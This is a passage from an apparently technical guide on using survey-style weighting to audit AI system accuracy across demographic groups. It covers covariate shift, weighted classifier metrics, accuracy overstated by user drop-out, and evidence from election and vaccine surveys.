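Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, applied these ideas to a model that predicts whether a person will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. They had outcomes for 25,825 people from the CT group of the National Lung Screening Trial. They wanted to estimate the model's error among all Americans who met the trial's entry criteria, mainly an age of 55 to 74 and a long history of smoking. Everyone in the trial met those criteria, so a single weight for the whole group would not have changed the estimate.

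The reference sample was NHANES, a national health survey, which included 189 eligible people with complete data. NHANES recorded the same characteristics as the trial but did not follow people to see who developed cancer. The trial's participants were more educated and less racially diverse than the eligible people in the survey.

The researchers fitted the model on half of the trial data, using age, body mass index, race, education, cancer history and several measures of smoking. They tested it on the other half with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, but even a perfectly calibrated forecast has an expected score of about 0.02 for people with a 2% risk and about 0.05 for people with a 5% risk. Characteristics that raise the risk of cancer, such as years of smoking, are therefore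 likely to be prediction error modifiers.

They compared three ways to carry the error over to the eligible population:

- The weighting estimator gives each trial participant a weight based on how much more common people like them are in the survey than in the trial.
- The conditional-loss estimator predicts each person's squared error from their characteristics and averages the predictions over the survey.
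- The doubly robust estimator combines the two, as in the previous section.

The weights are *inverse odds*, $\{1-p(x)\}/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the chance that a member of the pooled file with characteristics $x$ comes from the trial. Using them corrects the pooling shortcut from the previous section. In the town's pooled file, the inverse odds are 800/1,900 for a younger person and 200/100 for an older one. Older people then make up 20% of the weighted logs, which is the correct share. The size of the survey changes all the inverse odds by the same factor, which cancels. Morrison and colleagues also used NHANES's design weights, because NHANES deliberately over-samples some groups.

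| Estimator | Brier score among eligible Americans | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Conditional loss | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates were substantially higher than the uncorrected error from the trial, so the trial alone probably understated the model's error in the eligible population. The agreement among the estimates is reassuring about the formulas, but it is little evidence about the effect of unrecorded differences, because all three used the same characteristics. The standard errors are also large, at 10% to 14% of the estimates.

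Nobody knows the true error for the eligible population, so the researchers checked their method by splitting the trial into an artificial source and target, with known outcomes in both. The corrected estimates came close to the target's actual error, but the uncorrected one did not. However, they made the split so that the recorded characteristics accounted for any difference in cancer rates between the two parts, so the check tested the calculation but not the assumption behind it. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, a 2023 paper on the same problem, calls that assumption untestable when the target population has no outcome data.

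<br>

The lung-cancer model is also an easier case than dictation. Its only inputs are characteristics that NHANES records, so its error depends on those characteristics and on whether the person develops cancer. A speech recogniser's input is a recording, and no reference survey contains recordings of what non-users would have dictated, so the auditor has to rely more heavily on the assumption that selection is ignorable.

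### Measures other than accuracy

Many AI systems sort cases into two classes, and testers report several measures for them. Imagine a phone feature that warns of scam calls, tested on one call for each older person. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the call is a scam and $\hat Y_i$ be 1 if the phone gives a warning. The *true-positive rate*, or sensitivity, is the share of scams that trigger a warning. The *positive predictive value* is the share of warnings that are right. Their weighted versions are

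$$\mathrm{TPR}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,Y_i\hat Y_i}{\sum_i w_i\,Y_i},\qquad \mathrm{PPV}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,Y_i\hat Y_i}{\sum_i w_i\,\hat Y_i}.$$

A weight shared by the whole group cancels out of both measures, just as it cancels out of accuracy. But each measure is an average over only some of the calls, and those calls have their own mix of people.

Suppose 10% of calls to frequent technology users are scams, compared with 30% of calls to other older people. The feature catches 95% of the scams aimed at frequent users and 75% of those aimed at the others. With the 90:10 mix in the logs, frequent users receive three-quarters of the scams, so the true-positive rate is 90%. With the population's 50:50 mix, they receive only a quarter, so the rate is 80%. Averaging 95% and 75% by population shares would give 85%, which is too high because the others receive more of the scams. The weighted formula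 accounts for this difference and gives 80%.

Weighting can change the positive predictive value even if the feature works equally well for everyone. Suppose that for both kinds of older people it catches 90% of scams and gives no warning for 90% of honest calls. Its accuracy and true-positive rate are 90% under any weights. But scams are 12% of calls in the logs and 20% in the population, so weighting raises the positive predictive value from 55% to 69%. Technology use is therefore a modifier for positive predictive value, but not for accuracy or the true-positive rate.

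An auditor without person-by-person records can calculate the change from published figures:

$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{\rho\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\rho\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\rho)(1-\mathrm{TNR})},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of scams in the target population and TNR, the true-negative rate or specificity, is the share of honest calls that trigger no warning. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) provides code for this calculation, which assumes that the two rates are the same in the new population. The code also offers two alternatives, one that keeps the predictive values fixed and one that assumes a common change in odds. The choice matters, because in the example with unequal detection the true-positive rate does not stay fixed.

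The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Since it compares pairs, Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, weight each pair by the product of its two weights:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{\sum_{i:Y_i=1}\sum_{j:Y_j=0}w_iw_j\,\mathbf 1(r_i>r_j)}{\sum_{i:Y_i=1}\sum_{j:Y_j=0}w_iw_j},$$

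where $r_i$ is the model's score for case $i$. Many of the pairs compare people from different parts of the group, so the AUC for older people is generally not an average of the AUCs for frequent and infrequent technology users.

*Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that predicted diabetes from age and body mass index for 5,752 adults in NHANES. The same model had an AUC of 0.743 without survey weights and 0.775 with them. People aged 60 to 79 were 40% of the sample but 27% of the population, so weighting counted younger adults more heavily. This probably raised the AUC because a model based largely on age can easily rank an older person with diabetes above a young person without it. Weighting can therefore make a model look better as well as worse. Oh and colleagues stress that neither figure is inherently correct, since one describes the sample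 and the other the population.

### Tests of weighted evaluation

In *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, Wadekar and Reiter (2024) tested weighted accuracy measures against known population values. They treated 116,761 respondents to an American drug-use survey as a complete population and drew samples of 10,000, taking about a quarter of the oldest people but only 6% of those aged 18 to 25. They trained three classifiers on 80% of each sample to predict illicit drug use and tested them on the rest. They then applied each classifier to the whole population to find its actual true-positive and true-negative rates, and repeated this 500 times. Unweighted test results could misrepresent the population rates, and weighted results were closer to them.

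The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had set the participation probabilities themselves. Those probabilities depended only on age band, so the weights cancel within any one band. The experiment therefore supports weighting for the overall figure, or for a group that spans several age bands, such as women. It offers no evidence that weighting improves the figure for the oldest people.

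Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, used 4,591 answers from a Pew Research Center survey to predict, on a five-point scale, how people expect AI to affect society. For each person, their system produced a set of possible answers that should contain the real one 90% of the time. They measured how often it did in each of 12 groups defined by race and education. (They call this rate "coverage", which is unrelated to coverage of a population.) With their strongest model, the gap in this rate between the best and worst groups averaged 11.5 percentage points without survey weights and 13.5 points with them.

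Rafe and Das attribute the wider gap to weights that count under-represented groups more heavily. That can't be the reason, because a group's total weight cancels out of its own rate, and the gap compares only those rates. Weights that vary within groups, for instance by age, could have changed some of the rates. But noise may explain much of the widening. The smallest groups had only about 30 people in each test set, and uneven weights make estimates from such small samples noisier, which tends to push the highest and lowest of 12 rates further apart. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's weighted rate over 100 random splits of the data, the rates ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%, a spread of 5.6 points. The study shows that weighting can change the measured gap, but it is weak evidence that the true gap is larger than the unweighted one.

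### Explaining a gap between groups

A similar-looking kind of weighting is used for a different purpose, to explain a gap in accuracy between groups. After weighting to the town's population, the dictation system is right 72% of the time for older people. Suppose it is right 92% of the time for younger people, with 94% accuracy for frequent technology users, who make up 90% of the younger group, and 74% for the rest. An analyst might ask how much of the 20-point gap comes from technology use.

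To find out, the analyst weights younger people to the older group's 50:50 mix of frequent and infrequent technology users, which lowers their accuracy to 84%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, so technology use accounts for 8 points of it. The 84% is not the accuracy for younger people in this town, because they do not have a 50:50 mix. An auditor who wants each group's accuracy has to weight each group to its own population.

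Pfohl and colleagues use a version of this method that compares each group with the whole population, after weighting the population to match the group's mix of chosen variables. If no difference remains, those variables account for the group's result. They tried it on American census data with one model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and another that predicted whether they had public health insurance. The models' inputs explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups in the income model than in the insurance model.

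Explaining a gap in this way does not excuse it because, as Pfohl and colleagues point out, the method can't show whether some people are inherently harder to predict or the model fits them badly. If the dictation system makes more errors for infrequent technology users because its developers trained it on too few of them, better training data might remove much of the 8 points that the analysis attributes to technology use.

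## What if people are absent because the model works badly for them?

People who decline a survey often have reasons unrelated to its questions. Questions about volunteering are an exception, because people who join survey panels probably also volunteer more. In product logs, participation may usually be related to what is being measured. People who get poor results from a product have a reason to stop using it, so selection into the data can depend on the accuracy an auditor wants to measure, in which case it is not ignorable.

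Suppose 1,000 members of a demographic group start using a dictation system. It is right 95% of the time for half of them and 45% of the time for the other half, perhaps because of their accents, so the group's accuracy is 70%. A few months later, 90% of the first half and 30% of the second half still use it. The logs now cover 450 people from the first half and 150 from the second, so the measured accuracy is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 45% = 82.5%.

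If both halves have the same mix of ages, regions and phones, weighting on these variables cannot remove the extra 12.5 points. Every cell contains three well-served participants for each poorly served one, so measured accuracy is 82.5% in each. A participation model would estimate everyone's probability of taking part at 60%, when the real probabilities are 90% for the well-served half and 30% for the poorly served half. Weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.3 would restore the correct 70%, but the auditor has no variable that separates the two halves.

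In general, if $a_i$ is the system's accuracy for person $i$ and $s_i$ is that person's chance of staying, the logs overstate accuracy by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,a)}{\bar s},$$

which is 0.075/0.6 = 0.125 here.

An error of this size can reverse a comparison between groups. If the system is right 80% of the time for everyone in another group, it serves that group better than the first, but that group's logged accuracy is 2.5 points lower. Comparisons over time can also reverse. If an update cut accuracy for the poorly served half of the first group to 35%, and only 10% of that half stayed, true accuracy would fall from 70% to 65% while logged accuracy rose from 82.5% to 89%.

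Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled how such losses build up. In each round, a share $\nu(R_k)$ of the users in group $k$ stay, where $R_k$ is the average error for the group and $\nu$ falls as the error rises, and $b_k$ newcomers arrive:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k.$$

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) makes a similar assumption, with speech recognition as one example. In these models, everyone in a group has the same chance of leaving. A badly served group therefore shrinks, but its measured accuracy stays correct because every remaining member would get the same weight, which cancels out. The measured accuracy becomes wrong when the chance of leaving differs within the group.

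Suppose the two halves in the example are separate groups with equal numbers of newcomers, and each loses a fraction of its users equal to its error rate, so that $\nu(R)=1-R$. Each half settles at $b/R$ users, which makes the well-served half 11 times as large as the other. Accuracy measured from the logs is then 90.8%, although newcomers get 70% on average.

Retraining on the logs can make the loss of users worse. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, a classifier began with similar, high accuracy for two groups of equal size. After 500 rounds of retraining on the users who remained, one group had almost no users left.

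### Selection by inputs, group and true label

Pfohl and colleagues worked out which fairness properties carry over from selected data to the full population. They consider models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person has a disease. Their diagrams of cause and effect show what inclusion in the data depends on, which may be the model's inputs $X$, the group $A$, the true label $Y$ or a combination. To keep poor training out of the question, they assume an ideal model that gives the true probability of the outcome in the selected data. They examine three properties:

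- *Sufficiency* means that people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whatever their group.
- *Calibration within groups* means that if members of a group have a score of 30%, then 30% of them have the outcome.
- *Separation* means that among people with the same true label, the scores have the same distribution in every group.

For an ideal model that uses both the inputs and the group, the first two properties behave as follows.

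| Inclusion depends on | Sufficiency in the full population | Calibration within groups in the full population |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, group or both | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| True label only | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| True label together with inputs, group or both | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A model that ignores the group keeps these guarantees only if group membership adds no information about the outcome once the inputs are known. Separation carries over less often. It does so only if the model ignores the group, the groups differ in how common the outcome is but people with the same label have similar inputs in every group, and inclusion does not depend on the group.

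The researchers tested three kinds of selection in simulated data. They trained a model on 50,000 selected people and tested it on 20,000 people from the full population. The groups differed in their inputs and in how the inputs related to the outcome.

When inclusion depended only on the inputs, the ideal model's scores should have stayed calibrated. In another test, the data included 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of people without it, which doubles the odds of the outcome in the data. A person with a true 50% chance should then get a score of about 67%, which is too high. But the error is the same in both groups, so sufficiency still holds.

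In the last test, inclusion depended on both outcome and group. The data included 80% of people without the outcome in either group, but 50% of people with it in one group and 25% in the other. A true 50% chance should become a score of about 38% in the first group and 24% in the second, so the same score corresponds to different true chances in the two groups. The calibration curves agreed with the theory in all three tests. The researchers' census experiments did not include selection.

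Drop-out caused by errors belongs in the bottom row of the table. An error occurs when the model's prediction, which depends on the inputs, differs from the true label. People who leave because of errors are therefore selected on both the inputs and the label.

Even in the top row, as Pfohl and colleagues point out, selection generally changes average performance because the selected people may be easier or harder to predict. Weighting on the inputs and the group can correct the average in this row, but not in the other two.

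An auditor would therefore like to know which row applies, but the logs can't settle it. For a model with inputs $Z$, the relevant identity is

$$P(Y\mid Z)=P(S=1\mid Z)\,\frac{P(Y\mid Z,S=1)}{P(S=1\mid Y,Z)}.$$

The logs give only $P(Y\mid Z,S=1)$. A reference sample can help with $P(S=1\mid Z)$, but calculating $P(S=1\mid Y,Z)$, the chance of inclusion for people with a given label, requires labels for people who are absent. In the dictation example, two quite different histories produce the same logs:

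| History | People who started | Share who stayed | People in the logs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors do not affect leaving | 750 well served, 250 poorly served | 60% of both | 450 and 150 | 95% and 45% |
| Errors drive people away | 500 well served, 500 poorly served | 90% and 30% | 450 and 150 | 95% and 45% |

True accuracy is 82.5% in the first history and 70% in the second. A census of everyone who started would not distinguish the two histories either, because both begin with 1,000 people from the same group and end with 600.

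### Do errors drive people away?

Usage logs offer some indirect evidence that people leave when a model works badly for them. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) studied Asta, an AI system that finds and summarises scientific papers. Users who clicked through from its results to a paper's page were more likely to return, and these clicks predicted returns better than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings did. However, a click is only an indirect sign of a good result. The study also compares users by experience and does not show whether demographic groups react differently.

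For speech recognition, most of the evidence by group is self-reported. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented English dialects at four American sites. When asked how they cope when speech recognition fails, 49.8% included "stop using technology" among their answers. The share ranged from 22 of 61 people on the Gulf Coast to 20 of 25 in Tucson, where most participants were Native American.

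These figures are hard to convert into drop-out rates. All participants reported regular use of voice technology, so many may have stopped only for a while or given up just one product. People who had abandoned voice technology altogether were missing from the survey, as they would be from logs. The survey also had no comparison group of people whose dialects the systems handle well.

Logs can also mislead because people who keep using a system may adapt their speech to it. In the survey, 58% of participants in Atlanta said they modified their speech or switched dialect when the system failed, and 71% of those at the other sites slowed down. One person described putting on "my white voice" for Siri. Accuracy on these users' ordinary speech is probably lower than accuracy measured from their logs.

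*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter. Of the 59 who said how often they used voice assistants, 32% used one daily, compared with an estimated 57% of the general American population. Poor recognition kept 58% from using assistants more. But 37% did not want others to overhear them and 22% found speaking too much effort, so better recognition would probably close only part of the gap.

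The survey also allows a rough test of selection within the group. Speech recognition tends to make more errors for people with more severe stutters, so if errors drive people away, those people should use it less. Lea and colleagues found no significant relationship between severity and how often people used assistants or dictation. With only 12 people in the mild category and 18 in the severe one, they could easily have missed a real effect, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the people with the most errors always leave.

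Others may never start using AI because it works badly in their language. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, compared AI use in 147 countries and other economies. Where the main language has little digital text, the share of working-age people using AI was 2.1 percentage points lower than expected from income, electricity, internet access and age. This gap is about a fifth (95% interval 4% to 38%) of the roughly 10% who use AI in those countries. Two of the three alternative methods they tried gave intervals that just included zero. Poor performance in these languages is a plausible cause, but the study did not measure how accurate AI is for the people who speak them.

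*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) also says that performance probably affects adoption. At the extreme, a product may not support a person's language. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) gives Wolof, Igbo and Haitian Creole as examples, and notes that error rates miss this failure because there is no output to score.

None of these studies both measured each person's error rate and tracked who dropped out across several demographic groups. An auditor therefore has good reason to suspect that errors affect drop-out, but little basis for estimating the size of the effect in any group.

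### Using early records and finding people who left

The simplest remedy is to measure accuracy before people have had much reason to leave. An auditor can take each person's first session and count each person once. In the example, this gives the correct 70%, because the first sessions come from all 1,000 people. This method works only if the company keeps the records of people who later leave. Excluding deactivated accounts, as OpenAI does for its Signals statistics, would remove some of those records.

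First sessions must also resemble later ones. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users' task completion rose by only 0–2% over their time with the chatbot, while the differences between light and heavy users were roughly ten times larger. This is encouraging, although task completion is not the same as accuracy. Users also narrowed the range of tasks they tried by 10–30%, and people who joined later behaved differently from earlier ones, so first sessions from one month may not represent other months. With speech systems, people may also get better results as they learn to adapt how they speak. First sessions would then understate the accuracy people get later, though those sessions may be a better guide to accuracy on natural speech.

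An auditor who needs accuracy in later use can instead model drop-out from early errors. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) offers a template. It predicts how long people keep using a chatbot from how varied their messages were in their first three to five sessions. With the early error rate $e_i$ in place of variety, the model would be

$$\log T_i=\beta_0+\beta_1 e_i+\sigma\varepsilon_i,$$

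where $T_i$ is the remaining time of use and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation. The auditor would use the model to estimate each person's chance of staying, then weight the later records by its inverse. The early errors don't have to cause the drop-out, as long as they predict it. In the original study, an increase of 0.01 in the measure of variety went with 4–6% more days of use. It did not test early errors.

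How well this works depends on how much information the early records contain. If the auditor in the example knows only whether each person's first dictation was right, weighting lowers the estimate from 82.5% to 78.4%. If the auditor knows how many of the first ten were right, the estimate falls to 70.8%, close to the true 70%. This calculation assumes that everyone makes ten dictations before deciding whether to leave, and that 90% of the well-served half and 30% of the poorly served half stay, whatever their early results. In practice, people who leave after one bad attempt provide the least information, and they may be the ones the auditor most needs to know about.

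Finding and testing people after they leave requires fewer assumptions about why they left. In the example, 350 of the 400 leavers come from the poorly served half, so accuracy among leavers is 51.25%. If the auditor tests a random sample of leavers and everyone takes part, the combined estimate is 0.6 × 82.5% + 0.4 × 51.25% = 70%. If the well-served leavers are twice as likely to take part as the poorly served ones, the estimate is 71.9%, which is still much closer to 70% than the 82.5% measured among people who stayed.

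Many people may be willing to provide recordings. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% said they would give voice samples to improve recognition, though people who answer a long questionnaire about speech technology are probably more willing than most. Lea and colleagues recorded 91 people who stutter, asking each for 121 assistant commands and up to 10 dictated messages. Participants chose their own wording, which makes the recordings more like real use than a reading test would be. The researchers could measure errors directly, whether or not a participant still used the product. An auditor could give the same tasks to people who stopped using the product, but people who never used it aren't in the logs and would have to be recruited another way.

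## How close to the truth have weighted estimates come?

Survey researchers can sometimes check a weighted estimate against an election, an official count or a better survey, but auditors who weight logged data rarely have anything to check against. Weighting brought one badly wrong election estimate to within a percentage point of the result. A different weighted survey, with about 250,000 respondents a week, was off by 17 points.

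### What demographic weights leave behind

*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) tested weighting on people who had volunteered to take online surveys. Three commercial vendors each interviewed more than 10,000 of them in the summer of 2016. The questionnaire included 24 questions also used in high-quality federal surveys, on subjects such as voting, volunteering, smoking and health insurance. The federal results served as benchmarks, although they are estimates too.

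The researchers drew random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people and weighted each subsample in seven ways, using raking, matching, inverse-probability weighting and combinations of them. They ran every method twice. The first run used age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region. The second added political party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

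Before weighting, the estimates missed the benchmarks by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Weighting on demographics reduced this error by about a tenth, to about 7.6 points. The best procedure with the extra variables reduced it by about 30%, to 6.0 points.

For questions about personal finances, weighting made the estimates worse. The volunteers were better educated than the public but also poorer, and the share whose household had received food stamps was 13 percentage points too high. Demographic weights corrected the education mix by giving educated people less influence, but this made the weighted sample even poorer. A similar problem could arise with dictation logs. Older people who use dictation might own better phones than other older people, which would raise accuracy, but more of them might also have difficulty typing and unclear speech, which would lower it. An auditor who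 weighted only on the type of phone would remove one of two errors that had partly cancelled each other out.

Beaumont, Bosa and colleagues (2024), in *Handling non-probability samples through inverse probability weighting*, found a similar mix of successes and failures at Statistics Canada. They used answers given in June 2020 by 31,415 people who had taken part in earlier voluntary surveys on the agency's website. The reference sample was the Labour Force Survey, with 87,779 people, and the weighting variables were age, sex, region, education, immigration status, household size, marital status and employment status. They compared the results with those from a separate probability panel that had answered the same questionnaire. The weighted column below comes from a method that uses a decision tree to group people with similar participation probabilities.

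| Share of people who | Volunteers, unweighted | Volunteers, weighted | Probability panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a university degree | 64.5% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| Worked in the reference week | 65.4% | 52.5% | 50.1% |
| Usually work at a fixed place outside the home | 50.2% | 40.5% | 40.2% |
| Worked mostly at home | 45.6% | 28.0% | 19.3% |
| Have "more than enough" income | 32.1% | 23.8% | 15.9% |
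| Are very likely to get a COVID-19 vaccine | 74.2% | 69.4% | 57.3% |
| Are very concerned about large gatherings | 70.0% | 65.2% | 54.4% |
| Fear being a target for not always wearing a mask | 9.9% | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Order as much take-out food as before | 45.6% | 47.0% | 46.2% |

The first two rows are weak evidence for weighting, because education and employment status were among the weighting variables. The third row is stronger evidence, although having a fixed workplace is closely related to having a job. Weighting closed two-thirds of the gap for working at home but only 28% of the gap for vaccination plans, so an auditor who saw only the first three rows would have trusted the other estimates far too much.

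The panel is an imperfect check because only about 15% of the people selected for it took part. Beaumont and colleagues think it is less biased than the weighted volunteer sample, but some of the remaining gap between the two may come from the panel's own errors.

### Variables close to the outcome

In Pew's study, the extra variables helped most with questions about political engagement, where the average error was 22.3 points before weighting. Demographic weights reduced it by only 2.9 points, but adding the political variables brought it down to 10.6. The political variables helped because the volunteers included far too many registered voters, who are much more likely to have voted. Even with these variables, the share who said they had voted in 2014 was 17 points too high. Some of this may be misreporting rather than sampling error, because people sometimes say they voted when they did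 not.

The choice of algorithm made much less difference than the choice of variables. Adding the political variables improved the average across all 24 questions by 1.4 points, while no complex method beat raking by more than 0.3 points.

The best-known success for weighting also had strong variables. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) estimated the result of the 2012 US presidential election from a poll on the Xbox games console. In the 45 days before the election, 345,858 people answered at least once. Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. Before weighting, the answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

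Wang and colleagues post-stratified on sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. These variables define 176,256 cells, too many to estimate separately, so they used multilevel regression, which pulls the estimate for a sparse cell towards those for similar cells. They took cell sizes from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters because the usual government survey does not record party.

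Their adjusted estimate for the day before the election was 0.6 percentage points off Barack Obama's actual 52% of the two-party vote. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the median error was 1.8 points. The researchers did this analysis after the election but used population figures available before it.

Party and past vote predict how someone will vote unusually well. Once the model accounts for them, it matters less that most of the respondents are young men who play video games. An audit of a dictation system would need a comparable variable, such as how accurately other speech recognisers transcribe each person, and data on how that variable is distributed in the population. Exit polls record party and past vote, but population surveys are unlikely to record anything so closely related to a speech recogniser's errors.

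Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the Xbox study, argued in *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* that Pew had left out the kind of method most likely to help. Raking on many combinations of variables produces very noisy weights. Multilevel regression can handle more variables and combinations, so a better algorithm lets an analyst use more information. Mercer replied that many researchers had wrongly concluded from the Xbox study that the method "can fix even the most unrepresentative data". Mercer thought the method had also needed powerful variables and a source for their distribution in the population. Gelman agreed that the methods do not work without the additional data, so the two disagreed mainly about emphasis.

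The Canadian study shows that a poor algorithm can seriously distort estimates when the reference sample is small. With the large Labour Force Survey as the reference, all seven weighting methods gave similar answers. With the panel's 4,209 respondents as the reference, the estimated share of people with a degree ranged from 21.3% to 43.6%, against the panel's 30.6%. One method produced such extreme weights that it put the share very likely to get vaccinated at 78.4%, further from the panel's 57.3% than the unweighted figure of 74.2%. Grouping people by their estimated participation probability prevented the most extreme weights. But no method, with either reference sample, came within 10 points of the panel on vaccination plans, most likely because the eight variables did not capture how the volunteers differed from other people.

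### Errors for individual groups

An audit of group accuracy needs good estimates for each group as well as for the nation. In Pew's study, estimates for Hispanic adults had the largest average error of any major group, both before and after weighting. With the political variables included, their average error was 10.5 points after raking and 9.8 after a combination of matching, inverse-probability weighting and raking. Mercer and colleagues concluded that the matches for Hispanic adults were poor even with 8,000 interviews to choose from.

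The Xbox estimates did much better for groups. Wang and colleagues compared them with the 2012 exit poll and found a median difference of 1.5 points for groups defined by one trait and 2.4 points for 149 groups defined by two. Women aged 65 and over should have been one of the hardest groups to estimate, but the Xbox estimate of Obama's support among them was 49.5%, against 48.5% in the exit poll. The largest differences were in small groups, such as liberal Republicans, for which the exit poll is also unreliable.

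Weighting succeeded with older women because the few who used an Xbox voted much like other older women of the same party, ideology and past vote. Dictation is a harder case because people may stop using it when it fails, whereas people don't stop playing video games because of how they plan to vote.

### Why 250,000 answers can be worth fewer than ten

In Pew's study, estimates raked on the full set of variables had an average error of 6.3 points with either 2,000 or 8,000 interviews. The larger sample only made the estimates more precise, reducing the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5.

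The surveys that tracked US COVID-19 vaccination in 2021 had the same problem on a larger scale. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of them with the official count of adults who had received a first dose. The table shows the errors that remained after weighting.

| Survey | Typical size | Weighting variables | Error in May 2021 |
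|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state and some unnamed attributes | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Age, sex, state, education, race and ethnicity, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Age, gender, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income and, in some waves, party | 4.2 points |

According to Harvard (2021), the Facebook survey estimated uptake at 70% at the end of May, when the official figure was 53%. Bradley and colleagues calculated that even if the official figure was off by 5%, the survey's error would still be 14 to 20 points.

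Facebook's weights did not include education, and even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points too low. People without degrees were less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of the error. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Household Pulse did weight on education and race and was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship contributed, since it is related to both vaccination and answering surveys.

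An identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 shows how such a large sample can be so far off. Let $y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ is vaccinated and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i$ again be 1 if the person is in the data. If $n$ of the $N$ people in the population are in the data, then $f=n/N$ is the share of the population that the sample contains. The error of the sample average is

$$\bar y_n-\bar y_N=\frac{\frac1N\sum_i S_iy_i}{f}-\bar y_N=\frac{\frac1N\sum_i S_iy_i-f\,\bar y_N}{f}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,y)}{f}.$$

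This is the formula from the previous section for the error that drop-out causes. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Since $S_i$ is either 0 or 1 and averages $f$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting this gives Meng's identity:

$$\bar y_n-\bar y_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_y.$$

The first factor, $\rho$, measures data quality. It is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and being vaccinated. The second factor depends on the quantity of data. The third is the spread of the outcome, which is largest when half the population is vaccinated. For a weighted average, $w_iS_i$ replaces $S_i$ in the correlation, and $n$ becomes the *effective sample size*, the size of the unweighted random sample that would give the same precision.

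Uneven weights reduced the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses to an effective sample of roughly 167,000. The United States has about 255 million adults, so the second factor is about 39. With 53% of adults vaccinated, the spread is 0.5. An error of 0.17 therefore requires a correlation of only

$$\rho=\frac{0.17}{39\times0.5}\approx0.009.$$

In a random sample from a population of this size, chance typically produces a correlation of about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.00006. The correlation in the Facebook survey was about 140 times as large, although it would seem negligible in most research.

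A simple random sample of $m$ people has a typical error of $\sigma_y/\sqrt m$. Setting this equal to 0.17 gives

$$m=\frac{0.5^2}{0.17^2}\approx9.$$

For this question, the weekly survey was about as accurate as a random sample of nine adults. Bradley and colleagues likewise estimated an equivalent sample of fewer than 10 in April. A random sample of nine would have a margin of error of about 33 points either way, which would reflect its real uncertainty, while the conventional margin for the Facebook survey would be about 0.2 points and would greatly understate its error.

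Inviting more people in the same way would not have reduced the survey's error. If Facebook had invited four times as many users, the covariance and $f$ in the identity would both have been four times as large, and the error would have stayed at 17 points. The same is true of dictation logs. In the previous section's example, drop-out raised a group's measured accuracy from 70% to 82.5%, and the error would have been the same however many records the company kept. A random sample of 13 people would typically be about as far from the truth.

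The Facebook survey was wrong in India as well as in the United States. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares the survey's Indian results with India's official records. The weighted estimates were too high by an average of 37 points. Estimates from a survey about a tenth the size were too high by 14 points.

The Axios–Ipsos survey probably owed its accuracy more to recruitment than to weighting. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a nearly complete list of addresses, and provided internet access and tablets to members who lacked them. Its unweighted sample already had about the right mix of education levels, so its weights had little to correct. By contrast, Facebook could invite only its own users. According to *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (2023), the weights adjusted for adults outside Facebook as well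 as for users who did not respond. Users therefore had to stand in for people who had no chance of being invited. (The surveys' questions also differed. Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offered "Yes, I have" as one of the answers, which may account for some of the difference.)

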